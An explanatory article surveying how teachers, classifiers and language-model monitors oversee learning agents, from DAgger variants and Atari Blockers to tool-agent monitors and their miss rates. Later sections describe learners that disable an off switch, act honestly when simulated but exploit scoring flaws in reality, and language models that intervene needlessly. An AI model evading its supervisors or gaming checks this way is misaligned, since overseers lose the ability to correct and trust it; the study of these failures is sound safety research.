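| Method | Who decides | Interventions | Human actions | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% | 85% |
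| LazyDAgger | Robot | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% | 55% |
| HG-DAgger | Human | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% | 100% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% | 100% |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the human least often but kept them working longest. It saves the human time compared with SafeDAgger only if each interruption adds more than about eight actions' worth of time, and compared with LazyDAgger only if it adds more than about 52. Both triggers were necessary, since removing either one cut the robot's success rate without human help to 49%.

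The advantage of letting robots ask for help was clearer when one person supervised several robots. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots and played a card-matching game when no robot needed them. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks and asked for help 7.9 times on average. With HG-DAgger, participants had to watch all three robots instead of playing, yet they intervened 10.6 times and the robots completed 5.1 tasks. SafeDAgger did worst, with 22.1 interventions and 3.0 completed tasks.

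### Predicting when a teacher would step in

These methods now serve mainly as baselines. For example, *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a study of robots that handle objects, uses HG-DAgger and EnsembleDAgger this way. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes the choice between expert labels, robot requests and human takeovers as a trade-off among coverage, safety and expert effort.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, tried to combine the judgement of a teacher who watches the learner with the lighter workload of a teacher who waits to be asked. In their method, AIM, the teacher first watches two complete runs and intervenes as needed. The program then trains a score that approaches +1 where the learner's action differs enough from the teacher's and −1 for actions the teacher would take. It spreads the score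 backwards through time, much as Q-learning spreads rewards, so the learner can ask for help before it makes a mistake. Without this step, the success rate in a driving simulator fell from 82% to 57%.

As the learner improves, its actions match the teacher's more often, so the scores fall and it requests help less often. A fixed limit on disagreement among models is not directly tied to the learner's mistakes, so the learner may keep requesting help in situations it has already mastered.

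Cai and colleagues allowed each method at most 2,000 steps of the teacher's attention. The table gives the trained learners' success rates in the driving simulator and in a grid of four rooms. PVP is another human-gated method.

| Method | Who decides | Driving | Four rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Teacher | 61% | 20% |
| PVP | Teacher | 62% | 34% |
| EnsembleDAgger | Learner | 60% | 38% |
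| ThriftyDAgger | Learner | 58% | 42% |
| AIM | Learner | 82% | 63% |
| The teacher itself | n/a | 84% | 78% |

Counting attention in this way favours learners that ask for help. In the driving task, HG-DAgger used up its allowance after 2,000 steps because the teacher watched them all, while AIM's learner gained about 7,700 steps of experience. The extra experience is a benefit of asking, but it doesn't show that AIM picks better moments for help than a watching teacher. The comparison with ThriftyDAgger is stronger evidence for AIM's trigger, because ThriftyDAgger's learner had more experience than AIM's, about 9,500 steps, and did much worse.

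AIM's teacher was a trained program that Cai and colleagues assume always acts correctly, and the study included no human participants. The teacher also controlled about a quarter of the driving steps, so it intervened often. Like SafeDAgger, AIM learns to predict disagreement with the teacher. A teacher that intervenes only to prevent damage would instead need a score trained to predict damage.

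A request can also be useless because the teacher can't help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) studied robots that explore tunnels while a remote operator suggests routes. A simple alarm sounded when the robot had moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds, or when the area it had explored hadn't grown for ten seconds. The alternative learned from records of past missions to predict both how well the robot would do alone and how much an operator would help.

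The learned rule made exploration more efficient and reduced unnecessary alerts, both in simulation and with a physical robot. It helped novice operators without making experts do worse. But its reward measured newly explored area, so it learned when help would get the robot moving again. Waiting 12 seconds to raise an alarm is reasonable when a robot is stuck in a tunnel, but the alarm would be useless if the robot were rolling towards a stairwell.

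### The learner that is wrong and does not ask

The worst case for a learner that asks for help is being wrong without showing any uncertainty, because it won't call the teacher, who may be looking elsewhere. In the cloth-folding test, both of LazyDAgger's failures and three of SafeDAgger's eight happened because the robot didn't ask for help when its action was far from what the human would have done.

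In a driving example from Cai and colleagues, a car in front suddenly turned right and the teacher judged that the learner needed help, but the learner's models didn't disagree enough to trigger a warning. Later, on a curve, their disagreement triggered a request for help although the learner was driving correctly. Several models trained on the same demonstrations can share the same mistake, and adding more of them won't necessarily reveal it.

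Language models can have the same problem even when help is readily available. In *How to Train Your Advisor* (2026, first released in 2025), Asawa, Zhu and colleagues trained small models to advise larger ones. In coding tasks, the advisor normally commented after every five actions. With this advice, Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model at the time, solved as many tasks as before but needed an average of 26.3 steps per task instead of 31.7.

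The researchers also considered letting the larger model decide when to call the advisor. In theory this was the most efficient arrangement, since the model could ask only when it was stuck, but frontier models that hadn't been trained to ask rarely did. Asawa and colleagues mention this briefly and give no counts, so it is weak evidence about how often models fail to ask. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a capable model will call an advisor just because it can. The tunnel robots did learn when to ask, but their training rewarded useful requests.

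Engineers can't measure this failure by counting requests, so they need the teacher to watch some steps without being called. Random checks can still miss it. Suppose the room robot makes 20 dangerous moves without asking in every 10,000 moves. A teacher who watches a random 500 moves will see one of them on average, and has about a 36% chance of seeing none. Testing the robot on staged hazards, such as the boarded-over stairwell, is probably a better use of the teacher's time.

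### Sharing the job in Pac-Man

Amir and colleagues tested whether a learner could decide when to call the teacher while the teacher decided whether to advise. Before the teacher arrived, their Pac-Man learners had usually practised alone for 100 games. The researchers tried three triggers for asking:

- Ask Important calls the teacher when the learner's own action values are far apart.
- Ask Uncertain is Clouse's trigger, which calls when they are close together.
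- Ask Unfamiliar calls when the state is unlike those the learner has already visited.

At first, the learner's trigger alone decided when it got advice. These learners improved faster than learners without a teacher, but no trigger was significantly better than another. The triggers required little of the teacher's attention. Even with the most demanding one, Ask Unfamiliar, the teacher looked at only about 6,359 states before the advice budget ran out. The best watching teacher looked at 72,382, but its learners improved much more.

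In the shared version, the teacher looked only when the learner called, and then used mistake correcting. Once the teacher decided to advise, it kept watching until the learner chose the right action by itself.

With Ask Important, this worked as well as constant watching. The learners' average scores were 18.5 points higher, a difference too small to matter in games worth about 3,000 points. The teacher had to look at 64,711 states, 11% fewer than with constant watching, but its advice was spread over 140 games instead of 90.

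Sharing the job reduced the teacher's watching more when the learner had more experience. When the learner had first practiced alone for 300 games, the teacher watched 92,163 fewer states than under constant watching, and the process lasted only ten games longer.

Calling the teacher at random half the time, about as often as Ask Important did, produced lower scores and required more attention. The learner's judgement of importance was therefore useful, even though the learner often called unnecessarily. The other two triggers did worse than random calls because they missed most of the important states. A new state can be harmless, and similar action values may only mean that no available move is bad.

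These results support asking about important states only if the learner already has some idea of which states are important. Pac-Man had 100 games to meet ghosts. A robot that has never fallen has not learned a large negative value for the edge of the stairs, so with Ask Important it would probably not ask for advice there until after its first fall.

In a further test, closer to this situation, learners first practised in a version of the game without power pellets, which let Pac-Man eat ghosts. When the pellets appeared, the learners couldn't discover their value without help. Ask Important was still the best trigger for sharing the job, but Ask Unfamiliar did better than before, since the states near pellets were both new and important. Amir and colleagues expect triggers based on uncertainty and unfamiliarity to be more useful where mistakes are easy to reverse. For the first encounter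 with a stairwell, combining novelty and importance seems safer than using either alone.

The study didn't report how many fatal moves each arrangement failed to prevent, so reaching the same score with 11% less watching doesn't show that the teacher caught as many of these moves.

### Choosing an arrangement

When the learner can detect the danger, it should ask and the teacher should decide what to do. At the stairwell, for example, the robot's sensor can trigger a call before the robot reaches the edge. But this works only if the robot can wait for the answer. LazyDAgger assumes the system can pause during a handover, which is true of a robot folding cloth but not of a car at speed. If the robot can't pause, a fallback policy has to take over before the teacher replies.

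If only the teacher can see the danger, the teacher has to watch for it. With the wet floor, the teacher has to either watch until it dries or make the hazard visible to the robot, for example by marking off the area with tape that its camera can recognise. An uncertainty trigger wouldn't help, because the robot's sensors can't distinguish the wet floor from a dry one and so wouldn't make it more uncertain.

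When neither the supervisor nor the robot can see a danger, such as a rotten floorboard, changing who watches won't prevent the damage. The engineers have to either test each part of the floor before training starts, by loading it with more than the robot's weight, or keep the robot off any part they haven't tested.

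## Training a classifier or model to take over the teacher's judgement

A human supervisor has to be available for as long as the robot keeps learning, however the two divide the monitoring. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tested a way to replace the supervisor with a classifier. The supervisor blocks dangerous actions for a few hours, the classifier trains on the record of those decisions, and it then does the blocking alone. They called the classifier a Blocker, and later work on automated teachers still uses their scheme as a baseline.

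### Teaching a program to block

Because nothing in an Atari game needs protecting, the researchers chose one locally avoidable outcome in each of three games to count as damage. These were moving the paddle into a strip at the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

Training had three phases:

1. Human oversight, for 4.5 hours. A new learner played a slowed-down game while one of the researchers watched every frame. When the learner proposed a damaging action, the researcher blocked it, and the learner received a penalty. The software stored every state and proposed action, with a label for "blocked" or "allowed".
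2. Blocker training. With the game paused, a neural network learned to predict those labels from the screen image and the proposed action.
3. Blocker oversight, for 12 to 24 hours. The game ran at its usual speed and the Blocker worked without a person.

The Blocker gave each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and stopped any action that scored above a threshold. The researchers cared far more about letting a harmful action through than about stopping a harmless one. They recommend starting with a very low threshold, which stops many harmless actions, and raising it only until the learner can make progress.

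The Blocker also needed a replacement for each action it stopped. In Pong it always moved the paddle up, and in Space Invaders it kept the learner's movement but cancelled the shot. In Road Runner the learner had to choose again, and the Blocker always allowed the action with the lowest score so that it never blocked every action.

Learners without a teacher caused more than 10,000 forbidden outcomes in each game. Under the full scheme, learners caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, which still amounts to about 1,000 deaths over 10 million frames.

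An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had done much worse. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the rate of a learner with no teacher. The learner had reached situations that looked different from the Blocker's training examples, and the Blocker did not classify them as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 training frames and retrained the network. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

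Twenty minutes is little work for such a gain, so anyone who trains a Blocker should probably check the labels before relying on it. A quick way to find mistakes, which the researchers used, is to look at the frames where the trained Blocker disagrees with the human label. But the researchers noticed the problem because of the deaths, which on a real machine would already have caused damage.

Better labels can't fully solve the problem either, because the learner reaches new places as it improves. If the room robot spends its first day near its starting square, its Blocker will have few examples of a fast approach to the stairs. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further sessions as the learner's behaviour changes.

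### Why the Pong learner kept trying the forbidden action

To test whether a large penalty could teach learners to avoid damage without blocking, the researchers trained other learners that received the penalty but could carry out the forbidden action once the human phase was over. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the learner could earn in a whole game. The Space Invaders software limited every reward and penalty to one point, so that comparison is weaker. These learners caused far less damage than learners with no teacher, but their rate of damage did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games. They also improved more slowly than the learners with a Blocker.

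The researchers tested whether the Pong learner was forgetting the penalty or occasionally choosing the forbidden action at random. They took a learner with a Blocker and counted how often it proposed that action with both randomness and learning on, with each switched off in turn, and with both off. The table gives the number of attempts per game.

| How the learner chose actions | Still learning | Learning switched off |
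|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the top-rated action | 0.079 | 0 |

Stopping the learning helped, but removing the randomness while learning continued did not, so forgetting is the better explanation. In a 2018 conference version of the study, Saunders and colleagues explain that once the learner avoids the strip, its new experience contains no examples of entering it. As the network keeps adjusting to everything else, its estimate for the forbidden action drifts. Even after the learner had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and 30%.

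A Blocker doesn't forget in this way because its training has ended, which is one reason to be slow to remove it.

The same Blocker can also protect other learners. The researchers trained the Pong Blocker on one learner's play, then used it with learners that had different network designs, one that used a different algorithm, and one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden strip. It blocked every attempt to enter the strip, and all the learners mastered the game. An engineer can therefore try several algorithms without having a person watch each one. But the forbidden strip in Pong looks the same whichever learner is playing. Where damage takes many forms, as in Road Runner, a new learner may cause some that were missing from the Blocker's training data.

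### What the human hours depend on

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend watching as

$$C=t\times\rho\times N$$

where $t$ is the time needed to label one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophe the learner attempts, and $N$ is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong a label took 0.8 seconds, the learner attempted a catastrophe once every 166 observations, and 120 examples were enough:

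$$0.8\times166\times120\approx15{,}900\text{ seconds}\approx4.4\text{ hours}$$

These conditions were favourable because a new learner constantly tried to enter the strip. After 200,000 frames it had mostly learned to avoid the strip, and attempts fell to about one per 100,000 observations. If the learner had been that careful from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days of continuous watching, or nearly a year of eight-hour days, weekends included.

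The formula implies that the more careful the learner, the longer a person has to watch it to train a Blocker. Training also takes longer when hazards are hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms, the researchers treated walking off a ledge as damage. They estimated that a learner might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, which would take a person at least a year to oversee. They concluded that their version of the scheme would not scale to harder games, let alone to more varied environments.

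It did save time where it worked. In Space Invaders, labelling about 40,000 frames took four hours, and the conference version estimates that watching all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. (This assumes that the learner made one decision every four frames. If a person had to label every frame, it would have been 500.)

### Attempts to reduce the hours

Reducing the number of observations per catastrophe would cut the human's work the most, and the Space Invaders experiment shows one way to do it. The learner always started on the left of the screen. After a person had blocked it from shooting the left barrier a few times, it stayed beyond that barrier and rarely passed under the other two, so the researchers estimated that they would need 70 hours to collect examples for all three. They instead started some games in the centre or on the right, which reduced the work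 to about four hours. The room robot's engineers could do the same by starting some of its trips beside the boarded-over stairwell.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, went further by sometimes starting the learner next to an obstacle and withholding the penalty for hitting it, so that it wouldn't learn to stay away too soon. The obstacles were easy to recognise, and each label took about 0.1 seconds. Human oversight took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a four-legged robot. All of the experiments were in simulation, where collisions do no physical damage.

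Their Blocker also dealt with damage that a last-moment stop can't prevent. Before each action, the program uses a learned model to simulate several steps ahead, and four Blockers score the predicted states. If their average score at any simulated step is too high, a planner chooses a safer action. In one task, a sliding puck at full speed needed about 12 steps to stop. A version of the original scheme, with the same Blockers but no look-ahead, could protect a puck that braked at once but not the sliding one. The look-ahead brought damage close to zero for both.

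Another approach is to make each label more informative. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues used a small grid where the damage was falling into water, and let a planner with a learned model choose the actions while the person was blocking. They trained one Blocker on these labels and another on labels from an ordinary learner. The table gives the share of damaging actions each Blocker caught in a separate test, and the share of its stops that were justified.

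| Labelled steps | Planner: caught | Planner: justified stops | Ordinary learner: caught | Ordinary learner: justified stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 69% | 98% | 53% |
| 750 | 92% | 80% | 100% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 81% | 96% | 70% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% |

At the pace of the Pong study, a person could label 1,000 steps in about 13 minutes. The planner's Blocker, trained on 1,000 labels, caught every dangerous action in the test but still let the learner fall into the water 22 times during training. An ordinary learner with its own Blocker fell in 157 times. The test probably contained too few situations like those the learner later reached, so a perfect score on held-out examples is weak evidence that a Blocker is safe to use without human supervision.

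A person can also label whole runs instead of single steps. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which trains a filter on recorded data rather than blocking a live learner, obtained roughly 200,000 labelled states from 200 judgements, because each run lasted 1,000 steps and every state was given its run's label. These labels are crude, since most moves in a run that ends in a fall are harmless. They were good enough in the paper's simulated tasks because a few simple features separated safe runs from unsafe ones.

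*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives a more exact shortcut for irreversible states, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. Once the object is out of reach, it stays out of reach for the rest of the run. A person can therefore find the moment of the mistake by checking the midpoint of the run, then repeating this on the half that contains the mistake. This takes about 14 checks for 10,000 steps. The learners needed around 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than with earlier methods. But the learner calls for help once it is probably already stuck. That works if a person can put the object back on the table, but it is too late to prevent damage to a robot that has fallen down the stairs.

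People can also show the learner what is safe before it starts exploring. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) describes a method that learns from recordings of people and from their feedback, and reports about a tenth of the unsafe behaviour usual in reinforcement learning. If the people in the recordings can avoid danger, unsafe behaviour can come close to zero. The method needs a learned model of the environment, and the paper leaves its use on real robots to future work.

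Real robots already have automated teachers, but mostly for purposes other than preventing damage. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao et al., 2026) describes a system that learns from past human interventions and takes over when a robot arm stops making progress. Across five tasks, it cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%, and average success rose from 81% to 88%. This kind of trigger would not protect the room robot, which can move along the edge of the stairwell while still making progress toward the door.

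### Setting the threshold when damage is rare

Suppose the room robot attempts a million moves, 100 of which would cause damage. Its Blocker stops 99% of the damaging moves and 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore misses one damaging move and stops about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of its stops are needless.

The engineers can change this balance by moving the threshold. The table shows what an imaginary Blocker might do at three settings over the same million moves.

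| Threshold | Damaging moves caught | Harmless moves stopped | Expected misses | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.1% | 10 | about 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1% | 1 | about 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 10% | 0.1 | about 100,000 |

The best setting depends on how much time and effort a stop takes. A human teacher with a daily limit could never make 10,000 needless stops, but a program has no such limit. If each move takes a second and each stop takes five, the middle setting adds about 14 hours to 278 hours of training, or 5%. The lowest adds 139 hours, or 50%, which may still cost less than a new robot.

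The effect of false alarms also depends on where they occur. They only slow the robot down if they are spread evenly across the room, but false alarms in the only doorway could stop it from ever getting through.

If the Blocker catches 99% of damaging moves and the agent attempts 100 of them, the Blocker misses one on average, and the chance of at least one miss is 63%. For a 95% chance of no misses, it has to catch about 99.95% of damaging moves.

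Proving that it does so is even harder. The whole Pong data set has 120 damaging actions. A Blocker that misses 2.5% of such actions has about a 5% chance of catching all 120, so a perfect score doesn't entirely rule out a miss rate that high. Ruling out a rate above 0.05% with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 damaging examples without a miss. Even at the favourable rates of the Pong study, a person would need about 220 hours to collect them. For rare and serious damage, engineers will therefore usually need staged hazards or a simulator to test the Blocker.

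The same trade-off appears in commercial software. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a mode in which a classifier checks each command for destructive actions, such as deleting files in bulk, before it runs. The full system adds further checking to a first stage. According to the blog gu-log (2026), which summarises Anthropic's tests, this extra checking cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 real commands, but raised misses from 6.6% to 17% of 52 real actions in which the assistant had overstepped. With so few examples, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

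### Language models that step in too soon

A general-purpose language model might work as the teacher without training on labelled interventions, since it can already identify hazards such as stairs. It would also have to refrain from intervening when the agent's mistakes are unlikely to cause damage.

In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this on problem-solving. The learner, a small language model, wrote out its reasoning on 1,500 mathematics problems, code-debugging tasks and brain teasers. Four larger models took turns as the teacher. The teacher had the correct solution and saw the learner's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece it could wait or send one message, which ended its part in the episode. In a second version, the teacher saw the complete reasoning, the learner's answer and whether that answer was right, then decided whether and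 where it would have stepped in.

Teachers that saw the reasoning piece by piece intervened in 90% of episodes, on average after 18% of the reasoning. Teachers with full information intervened in 54%, close to the rate of a perfectly selective teacher, since the learner got 57% of the problems wrong without help. The models could identify which learners needed help when given the outcome, but without it they intervened too early to tell.

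GPT-5.2 intervened on 98% of the problems the learner would have solved alone, and GPT-OSS-120B on all of them. With full information, the four models did so less than 3% of the time. Early help turned a wrong answer into a right one in 25.5% of interventions, and a right answer into a wrong one in 5.4%. With full information, the harmful share fell to 1.2%.

The models differed a good deal, so overassisting is not inevitable in a language model. On mathematics, Gemini 3 Flash intervened in 37% of episodes, but on only 13% of the problems the learner would have solved without help.

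Telling the teacher to hold back made almost no difference in the one case the researchers tried, GPT-5.2 on code debugging. Told to intervene only if truly necessary, it still intervened every time, after about 50 characters. When the researchers showed it 300 characters at a time, it intervened after the first 300. It interrupted every time even when the learner was another copy of GPT-5.2.

Fifty people did the same job on 30 of the brain teasers, half of them with full information. The table compares the people with the models on those puzzles. The learner would have solved six of the 30 without help.

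| Teacher | Information | Episodes with an intervention | Interventions on puzzles the learner would have solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Piece by piece | 74% | 37% |
| Models | Piece by piece | 94% | 72% |
| People | Complete | 79% | 40% |
| Models | Complete | 71% | 0% |

Working through the reasoning piece by piece, people stepped in about three quarters of the way through, while the models stepped in after only a quarter. People sometimes stepped in on a solution they knew was correct, to confirm the answer or point out a flawed step, so an intervention counted as needless may be good teaching.

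The study measures help with solving problems, not prevention of damage. A wrong answer to a riddle harms nobody, and the game did not penalize the teacher for interrupting, so stepping in early was an easy way to be useful. The result is a good reason to test how often a language model interrupts before giving it a limited budget of interruptions, but it doesn't show how often the same model would stop a robot that was in no danger.

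### Language models that judge danger

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing that question. It studies monitors for AI agents that use software tools, where damage might mean sending personal records to an outsider. The monitor reads the task, the earlier steps and the proposed action, then allows the action, asks a question or stops it.

They tested a range of monitors on 4,033 recorded runs. The table gives the share of unsafe runs that each monitor failed to stop in time, and the share of safe runs that it interrupted at least once.

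| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| StepSafe, larger version | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| StepSafe, smaller version | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, the smaller version before training | 33.3% | 35.9% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |

Large models were much more selective here than the teachers in the study by Teo and colleagues, though the models, tasks and instructions differed. None of them was close to reliable. ShieldAgent missed the fewest unsafe runs, but it interrupted about two thirds of the safe ones. In 10,000 runs of which 100 were unsafe, GPT-5.6 Sol would miss 18 of the unsafe runs and interrupt about 1,730 of the safe ones.

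Training reduced both kinds of error in the smaller model, which instructions alone had failed to do for GPT-5.2. Each unsafe run in the training data is marked at the step where the danger first becomes visible and at the last step where stopping still prevents the harm. Training rewards the monitor for letting the agent continue before the first mark and for intervening between the marks. At the last step, it rewards only a full stop. Safe steps far outnumber dangerous ones, so the two groups get equal weight in training.

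The monitor also learns from false alarms. When it repeatedly stops the same kind of harmless action, it writes a rule explaining why that action is acceptable. The training program keeps the rule only if it would allow at least half of a sample of those false alarms and none of the similar cases that were dangerous. The room robot's engineers could apply the same test before relaxing its Blocker near the doorway.

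A language model marked the last safe moment, so the timing scores depend partly on another model's judgement. The runs were also recordings, so no learner was adapting to the monitor the way the Road Runner learner had adapted to its Blocker.

An imperfect automated teacher can still do better than a tired person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of the permission requests they saw. In a test that Hyrax describes, people asked to approve commands stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6%, and the classifier stopped 89%. The share that people caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

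But BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate test, using scenarios written for the purpose, in which the classifier missed 115 (81%) of the 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised and stopped 22 of 111 acceptable ones. The two tests used different commands and different definitions of a dangerous action, so both results may be accurate. Engineers who want a classifier to take over a teacher's job should therefore first test it on the damage they need to prevent, because a catch rate from someone else's test is a poor guide to a new task.

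## What the learner learns from being stopped

Suppose a learner can reach its goal by a short path that pays 10 or a safe path that pays 8. On a fifth of its runs along the short path, it makes a fatal move that costs 100. Without a teacher, the short path is worth

$$0.8\times10-0.2\times100=-12$$

so the learner should take the safe path. Now add a teacher that replaces every fatal move with a correct one, free of charge. The learner collects 10 on every run, and the short path looks better than the safe one. The teacher has prevented all the damage and has also taught the learner to prefer a path it can't survive alone. This is dependence, meaning that the learner behaves safely only while the teacher is present.

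A penalty $c$ of more than 10 per rescue would reverse the preference, because $10-0.2c$ would then be less than 8. A penalty is one of several ways to record a rescue in the training data, and the learner learns something different from each.

### Crediting the intended or the executed action

Each step normally adds one record of the state, action, reward and next state to the training data. When a teacher intervenes, the recorded action could be either the one the learner intended or the one the machine executed.

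If the software credits the reward to the action the learner intended, the fatal move appears to have led to a reward of 10. The learner then has no reason to avoid that move and may start making it more often. If it made the fatal move on half its runs, the short path would have an average return of −45 without the teacher.

If the software credits the executed action, every record is true, since the teacher's move did lead to the reward. But the fatal move is never recorded, so its entry in the table of action values keeps its initial value. An initial value of 0 does little harm when the other moves are worth about 10. Suppose instead that a robot loses a point for every move and gains nothing for arriving. All the moves it has tried soon have negative values while the fatal move still has a value of 0, so the robot proposes the fatal move on every visit. The teacher blocks it every time,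 so its value never changes.

The protocol of Abel and colleagues avoids both problems by assigning a large penalty to the action the learner intended, but choosing the size of that penalty is difficult.

### Which algorithms adapt to the teacher

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out how common learning algorithms respond when something overrides their actions. An ordinary decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Their modified-action decision process adds one more element:

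$$P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$$

This is the probability that the machine executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the learner's policy is $\pi$. Without a teacher, it is the probability that the learner chooses $a$. This probability can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a teacher that checks how the learner would behave in other states before letting it act.

The software credits the executed action. Three of the algorithms correct their action values in nearly the same way and differ only in which next action they use:

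- Q-learning uses the action with the highest value in the next state.
- Virtual Sarsa draws an action from the learner's own policy, whether or not the teacher then overrides it.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action the machine executes next, after any override.

Q-learning updates the value of an executed action in the same way whether the learner or the teacher chose it, so the teacher affects only which values get updated. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nobody intervened, provided the machine executes every action in every state infinitely often. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same policy if the learner also gradually stops exploring.

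Empirical Sarsa accounts for future interventions but not the one that its current action might trigger. Its equations sometimes have no solution. A fourth approach, direct reward maximisation, tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward. Evolution strategies work this way, and they adapt fully to the teacher. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which redraws the model as a causal graph, notes that a learner generally does worse if it ignores the rule that overrides its actions.

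A learner that adapts can evade the teacher in two ways. It can head for states where the teacher has less control, for example by disabling an off switch, or it can change its behaviour so that it doesn't trigger the teacher's test. Empirical Sarsa can learn only the first. Evolution strategies can learn both, and Q-learning has no incentive to learn either.

In the main experiment, a learner chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time the program sends it to the other one. In both places it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. Honest work earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns one more point in either place. Whenever the learner enters reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated learner exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the learner loses 3 points.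 The average rewards in the table follow from these rules.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| An honest learner, for comparison | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

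Each algorithm ended with the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The evolution strategy earned the most reward by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting a flaw in the scoring outside it. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which earned the least, arguably preferable because the supervisor can learn of the flaw from their failed attempts.

The experiments also used two small grids from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In one, a robot has to pass through a corridor where a supervisor stops it with an off switch half the time, but it can first detour to press a button that disables the switch. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to press the button, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not.

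The other grid contains a bottle of whisky, which gives a small reward but makes many of the learner's later moves random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, the algorithms that had passed the off-switch test, failed here. They drank the whisky because they ignored its effect on their actions, just as they had ignored the supervisor's.

Engineers can handle both teacher overrides and motor faults correctly by choosing which action to credit in each case. When a teacher overrides the room robot, the software should credit the executed action, so that the robot doesn't learn to evade the teacher. But if a worn motor sometimes turns the robot left when it chose to go straight, the software should credit the chosen action. The robot can then learn that going straight near the stairs has become dangerous.

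### An earlier result and its assumptions

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), had already shown that Q-learning could keep interruptions from affecting what it learns. Their example of how interruptions can distort learning is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing for that trip. With these interruptions, a job outside earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wants the boxes brought in.

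Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it eventually behaves as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa gains it with a simple change. Leike and colleagues add that the widely used policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, don't have it as they stand, though a similar change can sometimes help.

The proof for Q-learning assumes that the learner can get from any state to any other. It also requires the teacher's probability of interrupting to approach 1 only gradually, so that the learner can keep trying every action. Both assumptions are reasonable for a robot that someone carries in from the rain. They fail beside a stairwell, where the teacher has to prevent even the first fall because a robot that fell couldn't climb back up.

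### Ignoring the teacher is different from being safe alone

Q-learning ignores the teacher in the two-path example too, and it still picks the wrong path. It values the short path at 10 because it calculates values as if the best available move will always follow. That value is correct if the fatal moves come only from random exploration, which engineers can switch off after training. If they come from a faulty sensor, the learner will keep making them, and the short path is still worth −12.

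Virtual Sarsa does better if it is given the fatal move's penalty of 100. It then values the short path at −12 for as long as it keeps choosing that move on a fifth of its runs. But it can't learn the penalty from experience if the teacher blocks every fatal move. If the move's value stays at 0, Virtual Sarsa values the short path at 8, the same as the safe path.

The convergence proofs require the machine to execute every action infinitely often. They therefore don't apply when a teacher prevents all damage, because the machine never gets to execute the damaging actions.

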